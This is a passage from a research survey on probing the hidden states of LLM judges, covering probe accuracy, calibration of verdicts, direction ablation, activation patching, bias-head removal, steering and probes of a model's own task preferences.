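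Human ratings are expensive, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained their probes to reproduce a larger model's scores. They had Llama 3 8B answer maths and science questions, and DeepSeek-V3 rate each solution from 1 to 5 for qualities such as logic, fluency and factual accuracy. They then ran the same solutions through four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained classifiers to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings from the models' hidden states. To balance the data, they kept equal numbers of examples for each score, typically fewer than 100.

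The classifiers could use several layers at once and averages over all the tokens in the prompt. They predicted the ratings much better than the small models did when prompted. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating a text takes less capacity than writing one. However, the prompted models had no examples of DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so some of the classifiers' advantage may come from learning how DeepSeek-V3 uses the scale.

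A probe that imitates another model may also reproduce that model's disagreements with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other as much as the raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% to 66% as much as the raters agreed with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one quality with a verifiable answer. The problem may therefore be smaller for the logic of a maths solution than for its fluency.

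Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without any ratings, using answers from strong models as good examples and answers from weak models as bad ones. On the ten benchmarks, these probes averaged within about a point of those trained on GPT-4's labels. They did worse at ranking answers from 22 models to the same prompt. For Phi-4, the rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the probe trained on GPT-4's labels, though that probe had the advantage of training on prompts from the same dataset as the test prompts.

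Such a probe could easily learn to recognise the style of a strong model. On LLMBar's largest adversarial subset, where a weak model wrote the correct answer, the probe would then tend to pick the wrong answer.

### A null result on rubrics

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no benefit from hidden states when judges scored single answers against a rubric. They used 80 human-rated answers from each of two Indian-language benchmarks, Samiksha and Pariksha. The table shows average rank correlations with the human scores.

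| Benchmark | Judges | Judge's score | Best layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

They had expected this, because with only one answer there is no position or length difference to distort a comparison. But the judges' scores were unrelated to the human ones, so perhaps the judges couldn't do the task and there was nothing to recover. Eighty answers is also a small number for fitting and testing a probe. Finding no gain would be more informative on a benchmark where the judges' scores already agreed moderately with people's.

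The null result appears to conflict with the gains that Lai and colleagues reported. Mukherjee and Sitaram list four differences between the settings, including pairwise comparison versus single scores and adversarial versus ordinary texts. Those two differences apply to their main experiments but not to the null result, which also came from ordinary scoring of single answers. More generally, they suggest that reading hidden states helps when the error enters at the output stage, whether from surface cues or from poorly calibrated score probabilities.

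This explanation fits some of the results well. Qwen 3 14B's weighted ratings were unreliable, and its probe did much better. Haldar and colleagues' judges rated most summaries too low on fluency, and fitting the score probabilities to the experts' ratings corrected much of the error.

The coherence results are harder to predict from this explanation. Surface cues were poor predictors of the experts' ratings, and refitting the score probabilities didn't help, yet the hidden-state probe still did better than the judge's score. Researchers could call this an output-stage error too, but only after seeing the probe's result. To predict where probes will help with single texts, they would need a measure they can calculate beforehand, like the surface-confound score for pairs.

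### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A probe can also estimate how likely the judge is to be right, without choosing a text itself. This is useful for judges that write out their reasoning, because methods that rely on the probability of a single answer token don't suit a long response. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, let the judge reason and give its verdict, then applied a linear probe to the hidden state of the last token. They trained the probe to minimise the Brier score,

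$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability that verdict $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.04 when the verdict is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. If a group of verdicts is right 80% of the time, predicting 0.8 for all of them gives a lower average cost than any other single value.

The training data came from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains pairs with a verifiably correct answer and pairs with human preferences. Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with the confidence the judge stated in words, and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. If verdicts with 90% confidence are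 right 70% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.20.

| Judge | Test data | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | PPE, preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE, correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
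| Qwen 32B | PPE, preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was usually the best calibrated method on PPE and JudgeBench, and it needed about a tenth of the computation of sampling ten verdicts. The same was true for most of the judges fine-tuned to reason about comparisons. The judge's own words may have helped the probe, because the judge was prompted to express its uncertainty before giving its verdict.

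Good calibration alone doesn't identify the wrong verdicts. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to check. Radharapu and colleagues found that verdicts with high confidence from the probe were more accurate than those with high stated confidence, so the probe does help with that decision. The probe also gave high confidence to fewer verdicts, which would leave more for a person to review.

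On RewardBench, the probe was worse calibrated than the judge's stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are more accurate there, so their usual high confidence is about right, while the probe is underconfident. They see this as an advantage in fields such as medicine and law, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. But the probe may have learned how often the judge was right on PPE. If so, it would be overconfident on harder data, and anyone using it on a new kind of comparison would need some labelled examples to adjust its probabilities.

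## Interventions on the probe direction and the judge's verdict

A probe can predict people's preferences from a judge's hidden states even if the judge doesn't use the information that the probe reads. For example, a model's hidden states might encode that a summary is incoherent, but the model might still choose it because it is longer. To test this, Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, and the verdicts stayed about as accurate. Other researchers have reversed verdicts by making larger changes to the hidden states.

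### Decoding, influence and use

A probe's accuracy shows only that a preference can be decoded from the hidden states. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish this from influence, where changing the hidden states changes the verdict, and from use, where the judge relies on the information the probe decodes.

Showing that the probe direction can influence the verdict isn't enough to show that the model uses it. Adding a large vector to a hidden state might flip a verdict from "1" to "2", but the state may never vary that much along the probe direction when the model runs normally. Mukherjee and Sitaram say their experiments establish decoding and influence, but not use.

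According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether it matters to the model's behaviour, while inserting activations from another run tests whether the information is enough to produce that behaviour.

### Removing the probe direction

Maiya and colleagues prompted five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on MT-Bench again, but this time edited the last token's hidden state after every layer and after the final normalisation. If $x$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the probe's direction, the edited state is

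$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\, p$$

The subtraction removes the part of $x$ that lies along $p$. With $x = (3, 1)$ and $p = (1, 1)$, the fraction is 4/2 = 2, so $x' = (3, 1) - (2, 2) = (1, -1)$, which is at right angles to $p$. Editing every layer prevented any layer from passing on information along this direction at the last token.

The F1 score changed by at most 0.03 for both supervised and unsupervised probes. The largest change was an increase in the reported score for Llama 3.1 70B. Maiya and colleagues consider this evidence that the probes had not found features the models use when judging.

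They suggest two explanations. One is that several directions predict the preference about equally well and a probe finds only one, which fits the low similarity between supervised probes from different datasets. The other is that a model may use different features to express a judgement than to assess an answer already written. They fitted the probes to the state of the digit, but the model produces the verdict from the state of the token before it, so they may have removed the direction from a place where it never carried the preference.

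The last step of the model's computation is another reason to expect a small effect. The verdict depends on $(u_1 - u_2)\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the stored vectors for "1" and "2". Removing $p$ at that point gives

$$(u_1 - u_2)\cdot h' = (u_1 - u_2)\cdot h - \frac{h \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,(u_1 - u_2)\cdot p$$

If $p$ is nearly at right angles to $u_1 - u_2$, as unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions usually are, the last term is close to zero and this final edit hardly affects the verdict. The edits in earlier layers could still affect it, but only if later layers respond to changes along $p$.

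F1 is also a coarse measure of the direction's influence on the verdicts. If removing the direction corrected 20 verdicts and made 20 others wrong, F1 would hardly change. Counting the verdicts that flipped and measuring how far the probabilities moved would be a more sensitive test.

### What a null result can establish

A model can use a direction and still give the same verdicts without it. Suppose a hidden state contains the preference twice, as $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 if Choice 1 is better and −1 if Choice 2 is. The model adds the two numbers and chooses by the sign of the total. If the probe found the first number, removing it leaves $(0, y)$. The total halves from $2y$ to $y$, so the model is less confident, but every verdict stays the same.

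Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a similar example to argue that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs the information the probe reads. The experiments used small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Jiang removed the probe's direction and fitted a new probe to the edited states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The information was still there, so the size of any drop in the model's own performance couldn't show whether the model needed it.

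Jiang then removed probe directions one after another, where possible until no linear probe could beat chance. In some cases this reversed the conclusion. For one pretrained model, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing the whole set eliminated nearly all of its performance. In two pretrained models, the full removal reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters and did not judge texts, but the same redundancy among directions could explain the null result for LLM judges.

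Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes text a small model has memorised from other text. It reports that removing the probe's direction at one layer reduced the measured difference there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the difference partly recovered two layers later, and the model still recited the text. Maiya and colleagues prevented recovery along the same direction by editing every layer. But they edited only the last token, so later layers could still copy information from the tokens of the two texts and store it along other directions.

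Removing many directions can damage unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the repeated removal Jiang uses makes random changes to the hidden states, and that mean projection and LEACE are more precise.

Even a large effect on an LLM judge's verdicts would be hard to interpret. The verdicts usually agree with people's preferences, so removing everything that predicts the preferences would also remove much of what represents the verdict. The verdicts would change whether or not the judge had used any other information that the probe could read.

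The result of Maiya and colleagues therefore supports only the conclusion that these models can judge MT-Bench pairs about as accurately as usual without the probe's direction at the last token. It doesn't show that the models ignore the preference itself, and it isn't evidence against the probe's accuracy.

### Replacing hidden states in 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram changed much more of the hidden state. They ran each judge on a pair of answers and again with the answers swapped, then copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders should now choose the position of the other answer. If the verdict flips, the copied state contained enough information to determine it.

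They tried this at ten depths in each of 41 judges, using 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which most verdicts flipped. The median was 58% of the way through the model. The logit lens, which gives a provisional verdict at each layer, first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, copying flipped most verdicts at an earlier depth than the first lens match.

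The middle layers therefore hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode. The 58% is approximate because it comes from only ten depths and few pairs. It also applies only to comparisons. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the decision formed much later, at 90% to 100% of the depth.

The experiment doesn't show which information mattered, because it replaced the entire state. The copied state could include a judgement of quality, a preference for the longer answer, or a plan to write "2". The depth at which copying worked didn't predict how much a probe improved on the judge's verdicts (the correlation was 0.06 across 39 judges).

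### Switching off position and length bias

More selective interventions reduced particular biases. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the heads most responsible for position bias, which reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

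Finding the heads required removing them and measuring the effect. A common shortcut estimates how much each component directly adds to the score of an answer token, but its estimates correlated only 0.31 with the effects of removal. The shortcut misses effects that pass through later components, which is how about 82% of the biased effect reached the verdict.

For length bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted a probe to length and removed the direction it found from the hidden states, much as Maiya and colleagues had removed the preference direction. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, so removing a direction can have a clear effect on a judge. One possible reason their result differed from that of Maiya and colleagues is that they fitted their probe at the token that produces the verdict and intervened there too.

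Removing the length bias changed how the judges treated length but not how often they agreed with human labels, which illustrates why accuracy is a poor measure of influence. The result also shows that removing a bias doesn't by itself make a judge rely on quality instead.

### One evaluator, several output formats

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the model components that produce a judgement and those that turn it into an answer. They had five models rate texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, similarity, logical consistency, sentiment or helpfulness. For each task, they paired a text that deserved a high rating with one that deserved a low rating, and estimated which connections between components accounted for the difference.

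In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings. The grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, for example, has about 1.46 million candidate connections. The researchers then asked for a label, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating. They call the connections shared by both formats the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed on the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 were shared, 9 belonged only to ratings and 5 only to labels.

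To check whether the shared part is specific to judging, they switched it off and tested the models' general knowledge. In four of the five models, this usually did less damage than switching off the same number of random components, but it still did some. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, whereas random removal lowered it to about 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, clinical accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removal, so this model's evaluator seems to overlap with its factual knowledge.

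The researchers then recorded the activations of the shared components while the model gave a text a high rating, and inserted them while the same model was answering a yes-or-no question about a bad text. If the components carry the judgement, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes". The table shows how often it did, in percent. Asterisks mark results from 26 or fewer pairs.

| Model | Similarity | Helpfulness | Grammar | Sentiment | Logical consistency |
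|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0* | 66.4 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 41.2 | 91.7* | 31.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 22.2* | 25.0* | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0 | 7.7* | 14.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8 | 5.3* | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost perfectly on four tasks. The model answered with the new format's labels and never with "5", so the inserted activations carried a judgement, not just the token for a high rating. But the transfer flipped fewer than half of the answers in 16 of the 24 combinations.

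Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters. For example, the logical consistency task has three possible labels, so the inserted judgement may not favour one strongly enough. But Qwen2.5-7B flipped 99.1% of its answers on that task. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean the supposedly shared activations depend on the format. The case for a common evaluator is therefore strong in one model and less certain in the others.

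Their other evidence comes from steering, or adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They calculated the average difference between activations for good and bad texts on the grammar task, then added twice this difference to the activations on the logical consistency task. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In a separate check on Gemma-3-12B, random vectors of the same size lowered the average rating in all 20 runs. This shows that a vector from one task can influence ratings on another, but pushing nearly every rating to 5 doesn't improve the model's judgement.

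### A direction found by intervening

Feldhus and colleagues also found a single direction in one attention head without human labels. They trained a rotation of the head's activations so that copying one coordinate from the model's run on a good text into its run on a bad text would reproduce its rating of the good text. They then used that coordinate as a score, choosing its sign to agree with the model's ratings.

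The table gives the rank correlations with the human labels on RewardBench for this score, a supervised probe, and the probability-weighted rating.

| Model | Weighted rating | Supervised probe | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.367 | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.320 | 0.298 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.432 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.418 | 0.398 | 0.345 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.542 | 0.487 | 0.537 |

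The single direction beat the supervised probe in three of the five models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the probe had thousands of inputs but only about 200 texts. On sentence similarity, the supervised probe was better in all five models. On RewardBench, the weighted rating beat the single direction in four of the five models, so the direction is more interesting as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to improve scores.

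In Gemma-3-12B, changing this coordinate moved the average rating by 0.42 points on one task and 0.49 on another, while random rotations moved it by less than 0.01. This is unsurprising, because training selected the direction for its effect on the output. Logistic regression and PCA don't select directions this way.

### Why the results are compatible

The two-number example also shows why these findings are compatible with the null result. Removing the first number from $(y, y)$ leaves every verdict unchanged, but replacing the whole state with $(-y, -y)$ reverses every verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced the whole state, and Feldhus and colleagues transferred the activations of many components at once. By contrast, Maiya and colleagues removed one direction and left thousands of others in place.

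The location also differs. Maiya and colleagues fitted their main probes to the digit's state in the last layer, whereas the other researchers intervened on components or states they had found to affect the output. This difference can matter. In Jiang's pretrained models, the layer where a probe worked best was several layers later than the one where removing its direction did the most damage.

A researcher could test whether the probe direction influences the judge's verdict by fitting a probe to the activations at the token before the answer, about 58% of the way through the model's layers. They could then run the judge on each pair in both orders and copy only the component along the probe direction from one run to the other. If this flipped many verdicts, it would show that the direction can influence the judge. To test whether the judge uses the direction in ordinary runs, they could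 check whether its verdicts follow the probe's reading on pairs where quality and length conflict.

### Whose preference the probe reads

A supervised probe is trained on labels from people's choices, so its output isn't necessarily the model's own preference. An unsupervised probe avoids this problem, but its output may reflect which reply the model expected instead of which it prefers.

Researchers studying a model's own preferences use its choices as labels instead. The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B saw two tasks and picked one to complete. The 10,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, such that

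$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state after the model had read that task alone. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.86, and it correctly predicted 77% of choices. The topic of a task explained only part of this result, since the correlation was still 0.82 on topics left out of the training data, compared with 0.35 for a probe on a general-purpose text embedding.

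To test whether the probe's direction influences the model's choices, the researchers added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. On 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions had an average effect close to zero. The researchers describe the probe direction's effect as weak but statistically significant.

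The later paper on this project, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), reports a much stronger effect. Steering the same model at layer 23 moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction again had no effect. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, close to the layer used in the post. A weak steering effect at the best layer for prediction therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect at another layer.

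Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the probe follows changes in the model's preferences. They showed Gemma matched pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, each with a reply that carried out the task. Normally, the probe scored the harmless tasks higher by 4.52 on average. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher by 1.15. A probe fitted to a separate text encoder, which represents the content of the conversation, still scored the harmless tasks higher. This suggests that Gemma's probe reads an evaluation that depends on the character, not just a description of the task.

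Researchers could run a similar test on LLM judges by asking for the less coherent summary instead of the more coherent one, leaving the texts unchanged. The probe should then score the other text higher if it tracks whether an answer fits the model's judgement, but not if it tracks general quality or length. The test wouldn't separate a judgement from an expected reply, since both should change with the question.

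The task experiments don't show that judges use their preferences in the same way, because choosing a task to carry out differs from deciding which summary people would call coherent. The strong steering effect also may not hold across models. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted the model's choices even better than on Gemma, but Gilg and colleagues found no comparable steering effect with the methods they tried. They also found several orthogonal probes that predicted the preferences, so they don't claim that any one direction is the model's only representation of its preferences.
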